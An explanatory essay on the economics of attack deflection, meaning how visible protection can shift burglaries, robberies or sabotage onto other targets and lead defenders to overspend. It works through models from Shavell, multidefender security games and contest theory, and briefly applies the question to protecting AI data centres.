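# Attack deflection and overinvestment in protection among multiple potential targets

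## What does it mean to deflect an attack?

Attack deflection is the shift of an attack from a protected target to another one. A target can be anything an attacker might choose to strike, such as a household, a firm, a laboratory, a data centre or a country. Criminologists mostly call this shift displacement, and economists call it diversion; it is also sometimes called transference. It matters because when a lock or a guard only sends the attacker next door, the owner is safer but the neighbour is less safe, and together they have spent money without reducing crime. The neighbour may then buy a lock too. Economists developed much of the theory for burglary, and a street of houses is still the easiest example to follow.

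### Two houses and a burglar

Two similar houses stand side by side. One owner has put iron bars on her windows and the other has not. A burglar compares the houses and breaks into the one without bars. The bars changed which house was burgled, but there was still one burglary.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, used barred windows to distinguish three effects of protection. Bars may send a burglar to another house, which is deflection, or what Shavell calls the diversion effect. If the burglar picks the barred house anyway, sawing through the iron leaves him less time inside, so he takes less. This is the loss reduction effect, which Shavell, writing only about thieves, calls theft reduction. And if every house in town has bars, burglary becomes less profitable everywhere, so the burglar does it less often or gives it up. This deterrence effect lowers the total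 number of burglaries, which deflection alone never does. But one more set of bars barely changes how profitable burglary is across a whole town, so a household deciding alone ignores deterrence.

Hardening means spending on bars, guards, firewalls or anything else that makes an attack on a particular target harder to carry out or less likely to succeed.

Burglars describe much the same choice. *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (Blevins, Kuhns and Lee, 2012) surveyed 422 people in prison for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. About 83 percent said they would try to find out beforehand whether a building had an alarm, and about 60 percent said an alarm would make them look for another target. Of those who discovered an alarm only after they had decided on a building, half said they would give up the attempt. Fewer than a third said they considered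 bars, which is less than the theory would suggest. The percentages are rough, because the survey covered only burglars who had been caught and only 28 percent of the inmates invited took part.

### How the owners end up paying too much

Some invented figures show how deflection can turn into waste. Suppose the burglar makes exactly one break-in a year at this pair of houses, and each break-in costs the victim $1,000. If the houses look alike he picks one at random, so each owner expects to lose $500 a year. Bars cost $300 a year and, to keep things simple, make no difference once he is inside. The first owner installs them. Her expected loss falls from $500 to nothing, which leaves her $200 better off after paying for the bars. Her neighbour now gets every break-in and expects to lose $1,000. His extra $500 is an externality, a cost that one owner's decision puts on somebody else and that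 she does not count. (Externalities can be benefits too. A household that helps to make burglary unprofitable does the rest of the town a small favour.)

The neighbour can make the same calculation. If he buys bars, he will pay $300 and face even odds again, for a total of $800 instead of $1,000, so he buys them. The houses now look alike, and the burglar chooses at random, as he did at the start. Each owner bears $800 a year, up from $500. Neither will take the bars down, because whoever did so alone would bear $1,000. A set of choices like this, in which nobody gains by changing only their own, is an equilibrium, whether or not it is good for anybody.

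The collective optimum is the level of protection that minimizes the total of all the owners' losses and protection costs. In this example, it is no bars, at a joint cost of $1,000 a year. The equilibrium costs them $1,600. Protection above the collective optimum is overinvestment, and here the owners overinvest by $600 a year. Both owners acted sensibly, because each set of bars was worth buying given what the other owner had done or might do.

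All of this assumes that the burglar will make one break-in whatever happens. Shavell imagines a case in which bars on one house almost certainly send the thief elsewhere, while bars on every house cut the chance of theft by half. In the example, the two barred owners would then bear $550 each, still slightly worse than with no bars. If bars on both houses made the burglar quit, each owner would bear only the $300, and bars on both would be the collective optimum as well as the equilibrium.

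### The attacker's appetite and what he can see

A lot therefore depends on whether the attacker will carry out a fixed number of attacks whatever the targets do. Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, prove that owners overinvest when thieves can see both the protection and the value of the property, but they take the number of criminals as given.

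People long assumed that offenders set out to commit a fixed amount of crime. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) connects the old belief that prevention merely moves crime around with the picture of a burglar who steals to pay for an addiction and still needs money when he finds a window barred. Survey evidence partly supports this picture. Among the inmates who gave Blevins and colleagues a main reason for burglary, 88 percent named drugs or money. Yet 41 percent of the sample said that their burglaries were mostly spur-of-the-moment, and a thief who acts on impulse may not go looking for another target.

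Most German motorcycle thieves did not switch to stealing other vehicles when a helmet law made motorcycle theft riskier. From 1980 the law required riders to wear helmets, so anyone riding a stolen motorcycle without one was easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 50,000 in 1986, according to *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, an American guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Over the same years, car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts fell overall. Even if every extra car theft was a deflected motorcycle theft, deflection accounts for only about 6,000 of the 100,000 motorcycle thefts that disappeared.

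In *Private Security*, Hui-Wen and Png (1994) found in their model that extra security is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims.

Deflection also requires protection to be observable, meaning that the attacker can see or infer it before he chooses whom to attack. Shavell contrasts window bars with a safe. A burglar can see the bars from the pavement but not the safe, so the safe does not send him next door; it only limits what he gets once he is in. Its owner therefore has less reason to buy it, and the worry with hidden protection is that owners will spend too little. Owners can make hidden protection observable, for example with a car window sticker announcing an alarm, as long as drivers without alarms cannot get the sticker.

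Visible protection may attract thieves if they have no other way to judge what a house contains. Baumann and Friehe point out that a surveillance camera outside a house makes burglary harder but also suggests that there are valuables inside.

### Where a deflected attack goes

An attacker who finds one way blocked can change several things about his plan, including his target. The clearest example of a change of target is car theft in Britain. In 1970 Britain made steering-column locks compulsory in all new cars sold there. New cars fell from 20.9 percent of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, though the locks seem to have reduced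 some kinds of theft over a longer period.

The attack may also move to another place. Baumann and Friehe cite research by Priks, who found that surveillance cameras in the Stockholm subway pushed crime into the surrounding area. Attackers may also keep the same target but change their method. After British post offices put up barriers against robberies over the counter, some robbers came with sledgehammers, without much success. Attackers may also change the time, like the pickpocket in EUCPN's example who waits for the police patrol to finish. The Center's *Defining Displacement* adds a switch to a different kind of crime. One change often leads to another, since a new target may be in a different place and require different tools.

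These changes affect the owners of the two houses differently. If the burglar comes back at night with a better crowbar, the first owner still bears the risk, so she has every reason to consider it when she decides what protection to buy. Her protection harms another target only if he goes next door instead, because her neighbor then bears the risk.

A moved attack also doesn't have to do as much damage as the original. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new harm is smaller, as when a project prevents 100 crimes in one district and 50 more occur in another, and malign when the shift makes matters worse. Crime can also fall at places or targets that nobody set out to protect, which is called diffusion of benefits. In 2008, Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of crime prevention projects. The Center reports that displacement appeared in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators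 had looked for it, and diffusion in 27 percent. Police still often hear that prevention only moves crime around, so the Center wrote a guide called *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*.

### "Attacks move" and "targets overspend"

Many writers have inferred that protection is wasteful if it deflects crime onto someone else. Mikos (2006), in *Eggshell Victims, Private Precautions*, sets out the usual reasoning. The protected victim's gain only offsets the substitute victim's loss, and the protection itself takes money and effort, so "precautions that displace crime are necessarily wasteful". Mikos disputes this, arguing that the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to protect themselves most, so displacing the crime can reduce the total harm.

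The claim that protection deflects attacks needs different evidence from the claim that targets overspend on protection. To show deflection, one has to find attacks that would have hit the protected target but hit another instead. Overspending can be shown only by adding up all the targets' losses and protection costs and comparing the total with the lowest they could have reached together.

Bank robberies in Italy show that attacks can be deflected without the potential targets overspending on protection. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) followed robberies and the hiring of guards at bank branches from 2000 to 2009, when an average branch had a 7 percent chance of an attempted robbery each year. A guard cut that chance by roughly 40 percent, but about half of the reduction was offset by more robberies at unguarded branches within about 500 metres.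 Guarded branches nearby had no measurable increase. Because robbers moved only to unguarded branches, a guard is worth more to a bank whose neighbours already have one. A group of similar banks can therefore settle into all having guards or none having them, and may end up with too few guards or too many. In the paper's simulations, guards would probably not repay their full cost in most of Italy. In some densely built urban areas, however, requiring guards could leave the banks better off as a group, which would mean that banks there spend too little on guards even though robberies are deflected.

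American spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a case of the opposite kind, in which spending was judged excessive for reasons other than deflection. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimate that by 2009 annual government spending on domestic security had risen by $75 billion. They assumed, generously in their view, that the new measures had removed 45 percent of the total risk. Even on that assumption, to be worth the money the measures would have had to deal every year with 1,667 attacks of $100 million each that would otherwise have succeeded, or more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart judge the spending excessive because officials concentrated on worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were, a mistake that even a country with no neighbours could make. For example, one scoring method at the Department of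 Homeland Security added the likelihood of an attack to its consequences instead of multiplying the two, so a site that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection.

Overspending caused by deflection can be hard to detect by counting attacks. Once both houses have bars, the burglar chooses between them as he did before, so comparing break-ins before and after would show no shift from one house to the other. Yet the owners are still paying $600 a year for bars that each bought to send him next door.

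### The question for AI

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported talk of missile defence for such sites. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. When an AI lab or a country that hosts its data centres protects them in this way, does it reduce sabotage (deliberate disruption by digital, physical or human means) or push it onto rivals, smaller projects and other countries? And do labs and host countries, each deciding alone, spend more on protection than they would choose together?

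## Why do targets that decide alone spend too much?

Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, pointed out that a household's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of households as a group. *Alarming Behavior* (Collett-Schmitt, 2008), a dissertation on burglar alarms, summarizes his argument. The victim of a burglary probably loses more than the burglar gains. Protected households that divert burglaries to their neighbours therefore pass on a real loss, and too many households buy protection.

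In Clotfelter's model, protection changes the chance of a break-in but not the amount the burglar takes, and the model leaves the burglar's decisions implicit. Thirteen years later, Shavell modeled those decisions explicitly and let protection affect the amount taken. His short equations show where one household's interest differs from the interest of all households together.

### One household's sums

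In Shavell's model, many identical households face many identical thieves. All of them are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is equivalent to a sure loss of $100. Each household spends x on protection. A thief who gets in takes s(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar of protection reduces it by less than the one before.

A thief decides how many houses to enter. If he enters b of them he takes b·s(x) altogether, at a cost to himself in effort of c(b), and each further house costs him more effort than the last. He stops when the next house would cost him as much as he could take from it. In symbols, he stops when s(x) = c'(b), where c' is the effort cost of one more house. If every household protects itself better, each house yields less and he stops sooner. With t thieves and h households, each household's chance of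 a break-in is

p(x) = (t/h) · b(x)

and it falls as the general level of protection rises. That fall is the deterrence effect.

One household among thousands cannot shift the general level, but it can stand out from it. Let x' be what the other households spend, and let p(x|x') be the chance of a break-in at a household that spends x while the others spend x'. The household chooses x to make its expected loss plus its spending as small as possible:

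p(x|x')s(x) + x

It goes on adding protection until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar, which happens when

−p₁(x|x')s(x) − p(x|x')s'(x) = 1

Here p₁ is the change in the household's own chance of a break-in when it alone spends another dollar, and s' is the change in what a thief would take. Both are negative, and the minus signs turn them into savings. The first term is the deflection effect and the second is the loss reduction effect.

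In equilibrium every household picks the same x. As with the two barred houses, none deflects attacks onto the others, and any household that cut back alone would be worse off.

### What the households would choose together

If the households could sign one agreement about x, they would minimize p(x)s(x) + x. This looks almost the same as the sum that each household does alone, but the chance of a break-in now depends on what they all do at once. They would stop adding protection when

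−p'(x)s(x) − p(x)s'(x) = 1

where p' is the change in everybody's chance of a break-in when they all spend another dollar. The first term is now the deterrence effect. The loss reduction term is the same one that each household counts for itself, so it cancels when one compares the two conditions at the same level of protection:

private benefit − collective benefit = deflection effect − deterrence effect

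Suppose a thief would take $1,000 from any house and every house has a 5 percent chance of a break-in. Better locks cost $10 more and cut the haul to $940. If one household buys them alone, its chance drops to 3.5 percent because some thieves go next door. If every household buys them, each one's chance drops only to 4.6 percent because some thieves give up. A household buying alone reduces its expected loss by about $17 for $10, so it buys. If they all buy, each reduces its expected loss by only about $7 for the same $10, so they would be better off keeping the old locks.

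These figures are invented, and others can reverse the result. If the chance fell to 4.5 percent for a lone buyer but to 3 percent when everyone bought, a household deciding alone would save about $8 by buying and so would decline, even though each household would save about $22 if all agreed to buy. Shavell's Proposition 2b states that when protection is observable, households deciding alone may spend more than the collective optimum, less than it, or exactly that amount.

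Households are more likely to overinvest when thieves can compare houses accurately. Shavell sketches a thief who goes to the house that looks least protected but misjudges every house by a random amount. If his errors are large, one household's bars hardly affect where he goes, and the deflection effect shrinks towards zero. As his errors get smaller, the effect grows without limit. If he makes no errors and always picks the least protected house, a stable level of spending may not exist.

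In *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, van Ypersele and Hotte find that observable protection always harms the other potential victims, contrary to the view that its effect could go either way. A related model in *Property Crime with Private Protection* (Hotte, Valognes and van Ypersele, 2009) offers a possible reason. Criminals see everyone's wealth and protection perfectly and move freely between victims until an hour spent on any victim earns them the same. A victim is better off when crime earns more per hour, because criminals then spend less time on her. If her neighbour fits stronger locks, crime earns a little less and she becomes a more attractive target by comparison.

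The disagreement seems to be about whether bars on one house can deter a thief from robbing another house that has none. A thief who can inspect every house before he sets out has no reason to skip the unbarred one. But he may have to buy tools, learn a trade or spend nights scouting before he knows which houses are easy. If most houses in town have bars, this may not be worth the effort, and then the unbarred house benefits too. Amodio (2019), in *Crime protection investment spillovers*, assumes some friction in how criminals and victims meet. Protection in this model both diverts criminals to neighbours and discourages them from crime, so neighbours lose if the first effect is stronger and gain if the second is.

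The household in this calculation also pays for all of its own protection, which real households do not always do. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, expect people to buy too much of any protection that displaces crime, and say that public subsidy can make this worse. Their example is the home alarm that calls the police at no charge to the owner. American police responded to 36 million false alarms in 2000, at a public cost of $1.8 billion. Whether the alarms were worth that much depends on how many burglaries they prevented, which Cook and MacDonald say is unknown.

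### Whose losses count?

The collective optimum counts only the potential victims' costs. Shavell also works out what he calls the social goal, which covers everyone in society, including thieves. It counts what households spend on protection and the effort thieves put into stealing, but not the stolen goods. Shavell treats the theft itself as a transfer rather than a cost, because a stolen television still works and the thief has it instead of the owner.

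On this definition the only benefit of protection is deterrence, and the best level of protection is the one at which

−p'(x)s(x) = 1

The value of the stolen goods, s(x), appears in the formula even though the formula was meant to ignore it. This is because the thief goes on stealing until the last theft takes effort worth about as much as the goods, so preventing a theft of $1,000 also saves about $1,000 worth of effort. A precaution that lowers the probability of such a theft by 10 percentage points is therefore worth $100 to society, the same as the deterrence is worth to the victims. Loss reduction has no social value here, because a safe that keeps $400 from a burglar only changes who has the $400. The social optimum is therefore lower than the collective optimum, and by this standard even households that decided jointly would protect themselves too much.

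The standard suits sabotage poorly because sabotage destroys property instead of transferring it. When a saboteur burns out a transformer, nobody can use it any more, so the loss is a cost to society as well as to the owner. Shavell acknowledges that stolen goods may be damaged, or sold to people who value them less than the owner did. He also notes that anyone who wants to count stolen property as a cost and leave out the thief's effort can use the victims' collective goal. Clotfelter had already used the victims' welfare as his standard.

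For sabotage, then, the collective optimum is the better benchmark, and limiting the damage from an attack is a real saving. If the saboteur's effort also counted as a loss, deterrence would be worth even more, and the best level of protection would be somewhat higher than the collective optimum.

### Ten targets and one certain attack

Targets can spend a lot of money on the race when protection deters no attacks. The following example is invented, not taken from Clotfelter or Shavell.

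Ten similar targets face an attacker who will carry out exactly one attack a year whatever they do. The attack costs its victim L = 100. The attacker leans towards weaker targets without always choosing the weakest. If target i spends xᵢ on protection, the chance that he picks it is

(1/xᵢ) / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

so a target that spends twice as much as another is half as likely to be hit.

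Suppose nine of the targets spend 9 each. If the tenth spends x, its chance of being hit is 1/(1 + x) and its total cost is 100/(1 + x) + x. If it spends 4, its expected loss is 20 and its total cost is 24. If it spends 19, its expected loss falls to 5, but its total cost is again 24. Its total cost is lowest, at 19, when it spends 9. The tenth target therefore also chooses 9, and the equilibrium is for all ten to spend 9.

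For any number of targets n, the same reasoning gives a general formula. When all of them spend x, one more unit of spending by a single target saves it L(n−1)/(n²x). Setting this saving equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives

x = L(n−1)/n²

With ten targets, each spends 9 on protection, for a total of 90. The attack still happens and does 100 of damage, and each target still has a one-in-ten chance of being hit. If none of them had spent anything, that chance would have been the same and their joint cost would have been 100 instead of 190. As the number of targets grows, each one spends less but the total rises. Two targets would spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and a hundred would spend slightly less than 1 each, or 99 in total.

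An informal agreement to spend less would be hard to keep. Suppose the ten targets agreed to spend 1 each, giving each a total cost of 11. If one target secretly planned to break the agreement and spent about 3.2 on protection that the attacker could see, its chance of being hit would fall from 10 percent to about 3.3 percent, and its total cost would fall to about 6.6. The other nine would each bear about 11.7. Every target has this incentive to break the agreement, and a target that expects the others to do so has even more reason to spend.

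If enough protection can stop the attack outright, the best joint choice may be to buy it for every target. In the model of *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), full protection costs c per target and a successful attack causes a loss of v, so protecting all n targets is worthwhile only if v is at least n times c. With ten targets and a loss of 100, full protection must cost no more than 10 per target. At any higher price, the group does best to protect nobody. The paper concludes that targets deciding alone systematically overinvest, except when what they are protecting is very valuable. According to Collett-Schmitt, the economists de Meza and Gould reached a similar all-or-nothing result for burglar alarms in 1992.

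### When protection puts attackers off

Few attackers are as committed as the one in the example. Cook and MacDonald argue that unguarded valuables draw people into crime who would otherwise have stayed out. The richest targets also tend to be the best protected, which lowers what crime pays in general. A jewellery shop, for example, may leave costume pieces on open racks but wire the real ones to an alarm. Two numbers are enough to include this deterrence in the ten-target example.

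Let m measure how strongly the attacker responds to differences between targets. If one target spends 1 percent more than the rest, it becomes m percent less attractive relative to each of them. In the formula for the attacker's choice, x to the power −m replaces 1/x, and m = 1 gives the original example. Let e, which economists call an elasticity, measure how strongly he responds to the general level of protection. If average spending rises by 1 percent, the number of attacks falls by e percent.

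Now start with n targets that all spend the same amount. If one of them alone spends 1 percent more, its share of the attacks falls by m(n−1)/n percent. The average rises by only 1/n percent, so the number of attacks falls by e/n percent. Its expected loss therefore falls by

[m(n−1) + e] / n percent

If all n targets spend 1 percent more, their shares stay as they were and the number of attacks falls by e percent, so each target's expected loss falls by e percent too. The extra spending costs each target the same in both cases. A target deciding alone thus has more reason to spend than the group has whenever

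[m(n−1) + e] / n > e

and this simplifies to m > e. Targets overspend when attackers respond more to differences between targets than to the general level of protection. They underspend when e is larger than m. The number of targets drops out of the condition, though it still affects how far spending strays from the collective optimum.

The table gives the results for ten targets with L = 100 and m = 1, assuming one attack a year when average spending is 9. Joint cost is the ten targets' total expected losses plus their total spending.

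| e | Each spends, deciding alone | Each spends, deciding together | Joint cost, deciding alone | Joint cost, deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 190 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 192 | 182 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 184 | 176 |

The waste is much smaller when protection deters some attacks. When e is 0.5, the targets still spend about 50% more than they should, but their joint cost is only about 9 above the minimum, compared with 90 when the number of attacks is fixed, because much of what each target spends to outdo the others also reduces attacks. When e is 2, the targets spend too little because each ignores most of the benefit its protection gives the others.

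A loss reduction effect would raise spending whether targets decide alone or together, but it wouldn't change the condition, because each target counts that benefit in full either way. Attackers who discriminate more sharply between targets lead them to spend more. If m were 2 and the number of attacks were fixed, the ten targets would spend 18 each, or 180 in total, to avoid 100 of damage.

The comparison makes sense only if the targets can settle at a common level of spending. With a fixed number of attacks, such a symmetric equilibrium exists only if m is no larger than the number of targets. For example, with two targets and m = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 per target. Each target also has an even chance of losing 100, so its expected total cost is 125. A target that spent nothing would lose 100 for certain, which is less than 125, so spending 75 each is not an equilibrium.

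The threshold also depends on the shape of the formula. In the example, only the ratio of one target's spending to another's matters, so raising spending from 1 to 2 has the same effect as raising it from 50 to 100. Other models of conflict use the difference between the two amounts. Hotte and colleagues chose the ratio for their model of property crime because it seemed more appropriate, but admitted they could not be sure.

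Whether targets overspend can depend on how protection is assumed to affect their attractiveness. Suppose that each unit a target spends beyond the others cuts its relative attractiveness by a fixed percentage. With ten targets and one certain attack, if the cut is less than about 10.5 percent, no target finds protection worth buying, so none overspends. If the cut is larger, each target wants to spend slightly more than the others at any common level of spending, so no symmetric equilibrium exists.

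Finally, the example assumes that every target faces the same loss. If the losses differ, the waste would be smaller by the benefit that Mikos sees in displacing crime.

### Spending away the prize

A similar pattern occurs in contests where rivals' spending uses up the value of the prize. When several firms lobby a government for its only import licence, each spends more to improve its odds, but only one gets the licence and the lobbying produces nothing of value. Economists call this rent-seeking. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on models of competition over resources, traces the most studied formula for such contests, the Tullock contest success function, to research on rent-seeking. Under this formula, a player who spends x against a rival's y wins a share x/(x + y) of the prize.

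With two targets, the attacker's choice in the example reduces to this formula. The first target escapes with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and the prize is avoiding a loss of 100. If n firms compete for a licence worth L under the same rule, each again spends L(n−1)/n² in equilibrium, so ten firms would spend a total of 90 competing for a licence worth 100.

Targets are worse off than the lobbying firms, however. One firm wins the licence, so the ten firms together come out 10 ahead. The ten targets together spend 90 and then lose another 100. A firm can also stay out of the contest and lose nothing, whereas a target that stops spending becomes the most likely victim.

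*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models cyberattacks as a contest of this kind between a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens his attacks and makes each unit of the defender's investment less effective. The more defence there is, the more he can gain by finding ways round it. When this second effect is moderate, the attacker's best response is to invest more as the defence grows and to cut back only once it is strong.

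The ten-target example ignores this reaction, which could make deterrence weaker than the example suggests. If stronger protection at every target brought more attacks at first, e would be negative, and targets would overspend against any attacker who even slightly preferred weaker targets. Bono's model only suggests this possibility, because its attacker faces a single defender and chooses how much to invest, not how many attacks to make.

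Bono also discusses many defenders who face an attacker looking for the best combination of weakness and value. Bono conjectures that they would spend too much on private defence, since part of its benefit comes from redirecting the attacker to somebody else, and too little on sharing what they learn about attacks. This follows from the logic of the model, but Bono gives no formal proof for more than one defender.

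## How far can the race go when the attacker picks the weakest?

In the ten-target example, the attacker favoured weak targets but sometimes struck strong ones. Some attackers can compare targets more precisely. A hacker can cheaply gauge a company's defences with off-the-shelf software that probes for weaknesses, as Bachrach, Draief and Goyal point out in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*. If the attacker compares every target exactly and always attacks the weakest, a target escapes by being very slightly better protected than the weakest of the others.

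### Why no common level of spending is stable

The same ten targets again face one certain attack a year, which costs its victim 100, but the attacker now always strikes the target that spends least on protection and picks at random if several tie. If all ten spend 9, each expects to lose 10. A target that raises its spending to 9.01 avoids the attack, so an extra 0.01 removes an expected loss of 10. The other nine now have the same reason to spend 9.02. Economists call this undercutting, because it works like a shop setting its price a penny below a rival's.

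Spending climbs until it reaches 100. At that point a target does better to spend nothing and take the attack, which costs it 100 instead of 110. But once one target stops spending, the other nine can cut their spending to almost nothing and still be safe. The climb then starts again, so no set of fixed amounts is an equilibrium.

Shavell considers the same problem in a footnote, assuming that enough protection ends theft altogether. The only possible equilibrium is then a level of protection so high that nobody steals, because as long as any theft remains, a household can escape it by spending slightly more than its neighbours. Even that level may not be an equilibrium, since a household may prefer no protection to paying so much.

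### Keeping the other targets guessing

An equilibrium can still exist if the targets choose their spending at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. No target then knows what the others will spend, so none can plan to outspend another by a penny. The attacker still sees what each target has spent before he strikes. Png used mixed strategies in a 1990 model of two households, which Shavell describes in the same footnote. Hui-Wen and Png later found that when one potential victim adds security, the others spend more too.

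In the ten-target example, the equilibrium is for each target to draw an amount between 0 and 100, with the chance of drawing more than x equal to

(1 − x/100)^(1/9)

The chance that all nine others spend more than x is then 1 − x/100. A target that spends x therefore expects to lose 100 − x. Its expected total cost is 100 whatever x it draws, so no target has a reason to change its rule.

Each target spends 90 on average, or 900 altogether, and the attack adds 100 of damage. The joint cost is therefore 1,000, compared with 190 when the attacker was only more likely to pick weaker targets, and 100 if nobody bought any protection. On average, each target is as badly off as if it had spent nothing and been certain to be attacked. Each additional target now raises total spending by 100, whereas in the earlier case total spending stayed below 100 however many targets there were.

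In the example, all this spending doesn't change the total risk, because protection only determines which target is attacked. In most published models where the attacker picks the weakest target, protection can also make an attack fail or deter the attacker. The race then reduces the targets' total losses, but they pay more for the reduction than they would have agreed to pay if they had decided together. A fall in successful attacks is therefore no evidence that the spending was worthwhile.

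### Full protection for everybody

In *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, Lou and Vorobeychik let each defender choose the probability that a target is guarded. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not whether a target is guarded when he attacks, and he chooses the target with the lowest probability. An attack on a guarded target causes no loss.

Suppose ten defenders each have one target, a successful attack costs 100, and guarding a target all the time costs 50. If everyone guards 60 percent of the time, each expects to lose 4 from an attack, and any defender can avoid that loss by guarding slightly more often than the others. Defenders therefore keep increasing their protection until everyone guards 100 percent of the time. If one then dropped to 90 percent, it would save 5, but the attacker would be sure to choose its target, and its expected loss would be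 10.

So all ten guard all the time, and no attack succeeds. They pay 500 to prevent a single loss of 100. The ratio between the joint cost in equilibrium and the lowest joint cost the group could have reached is the price of anarchy, which here is 5. In general, with n defenders, a guarding cost of c and a loss of v, Lou and Vorobeychik find that it is

nc/v

as long as v lies between c and nc. It grows in proportion to the number of defenders, so twenty of them would have a price of anarchy of 10. If v is above nc, full protection is also what the group would choose, and nothing is wasted.

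When guarding costs more than the loss, no equilibrium exists. Choosing the odds of guarding doesn't help as it did in the previous example, because the attacker responds to the odds themselves, and another defender can always guard slightly more often. Lou and Vorobeychik instead look for the choices that leave each defender with the least to gain from changing. If full-time guarding costs 200, each of the ten defenders guards half the time, and none could gain more than 5 by changing. Together they spend 1,000 and still expect to lose 50, so their joint cost is 10.5 times the minimum.

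The race is weaker when a few defenders own many targets each, because an owner of several targets gains little by pushing the attacker from one of them to another. In *Multidefender Security Games*, the longer version of the same work, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik ran simulations with 64 connected targets. When damage seldom spread from one target to the next, splitting the targets among more defenders made almost no difference to their joint welfare at first. Joint welfare fell sharply once there were many defenders, and it was lowest when every target had its own defender.

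Lou and Vorobeychik were surprised to find that the price of anarchy usually stops growing in a more general model. The result changes because a target in that model may bear some loss even if the attacker leaves it alone. In one example from the longer version, a target loses 1 when left alone, 2 when attacked while guarded and 10 when attacked unguarded, and guarding costs 1. With 100 single-target defenders, the joint cost is 201 in equilibrium and 109 with no guards, a ratio of about 1.8. With 1,000 defenders the costs are 2,001 and 1,009, and the ratio never passes 2. But the excess cost has risen from 92 to 992. The ratio levels off only because the total loss from targets left alone also grows with the number of targets, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much money the race wastes.

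### Losing everything there was to protect

Bachrach, Draief and Goyal let the attacker see the security level each defender has actually ended up with, not just the odds. In their simplest case, two defenders each have something worth 1 and face one attack. Security of level s costs s and lets the attack succeed with probability 1/(1 + s). Damage can spread between defenders in the full model, but the figures are clearest when it cannot.

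There is again no equilibrium in fixed amounts. In the mixed equilibrium, each defender draws a level between 0 and 1, and the chance of drawing s or less is s². The average level is two-thirds, so the two defenders spend about 1.33 in total. This lowers the attack's chance of success from certainty to two-thirds, which saves them about 0.33.

The two defenders start with 2 between them, spend 1.33 on security and expect to lose the other 0.67, which leaves nothing. If neither had bought security, the attack would have destroyed one defender's property and the other would have kept 1, which is the best they could do jointly. If the attack struck at random, neither would buy any security at this price, so they spend the whole 1.33 trying not to be the weaker one.

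Bachrach and colleagues call the price of anarchy in their model unbounded, because the defenders keep nothing in equilibrium when they could keep something. Measured by costs instead, the ratio for two defenders is only 2, since their joint cost is 2 in equilibrium and could be as low as 1. Adding defenders makes the outcome worse. The highest security level anyone chooses stays the same, but the average rises, reaching about 0.94 with ten defenders. Those ten would keep a total of 9 out of 10 if none of them bought security, but in equilibrium they also keep nothing.

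The endless undercutting depends on being able to buy slightly more security than a rival. Bachrach and colleagues also give an example with only three levels, 0, 1 and 2, in which an attack that succeeds against one defender always goes on to the other. If each level costs 0.18, it is a stable equilibrium for both defenders to choose level 2. Both would be slightly better off at level 1, where each would end up with about 0.45 instead of 0.42. Alarms, fences and guards often come in steps like these, so real targets may reach a stable level of security more readily, and waste less, than models in which security varies continuously imply.

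### Lee's terrorist and the targets that cannot commit

In all these examples an attack is certain. In *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee 2013), the attacker can choose not to attack. A terrorist group first learns what an operation would cost it and decides whether to start one. The targets then choose their protection without knowing whether an operation is under way. Finally, the group looks at the targets and strikes the one where an attack is most likely to succeed.

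The order of decisions matters. If the group picked its victim before seeing anyone's protection, no target would gain by outspending the others. If it decided whether to start only after seeing the protection, the targets could deter it by protecting themselves first. In Lee's order, the group decides whether to start before it sees the protection and picks its victim afterward, so the targets can't deter it and each has a reason to outspend the others.

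An invented example with two targets shows both. A successful attack costs its victim 100, and the group values the damage at the same amount. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 125. A target can cut an attack's chance of success to p by spending

10(1/p + p − 2)

which comes to 5 for a chance of one-half and 22.5 for a chance of one-quarter. With no protection, the group would attack 80 percent of the time, and the targets would expect to lose 80.

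| How the two targets decide | Chance of an attack | Joint spending | Expected loss | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 28% | 28.3 | 10.1 | 38.4 |
| Together | 45% | 7.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 |
| Together, and bound in advance | 37% | 12.6 | 17.0 | 29.6 |

When each target decides alone, no pair of fixed protection levels is stable, because each target has an incentive to be slightly better protected than the other. Both therefore choose their protection at random. The chance that an attack on a given target would succeed ranges from 27 percent, when the target spends about 19, to 51 percent, when it spends about 5. Two identical targets therefore almost always end up unequally protected. This inequality is itself wasteful, because the attacker strikes the weaker target and the other's extra spending does nothing for the pair. Targets that decide together always choose equal protection.

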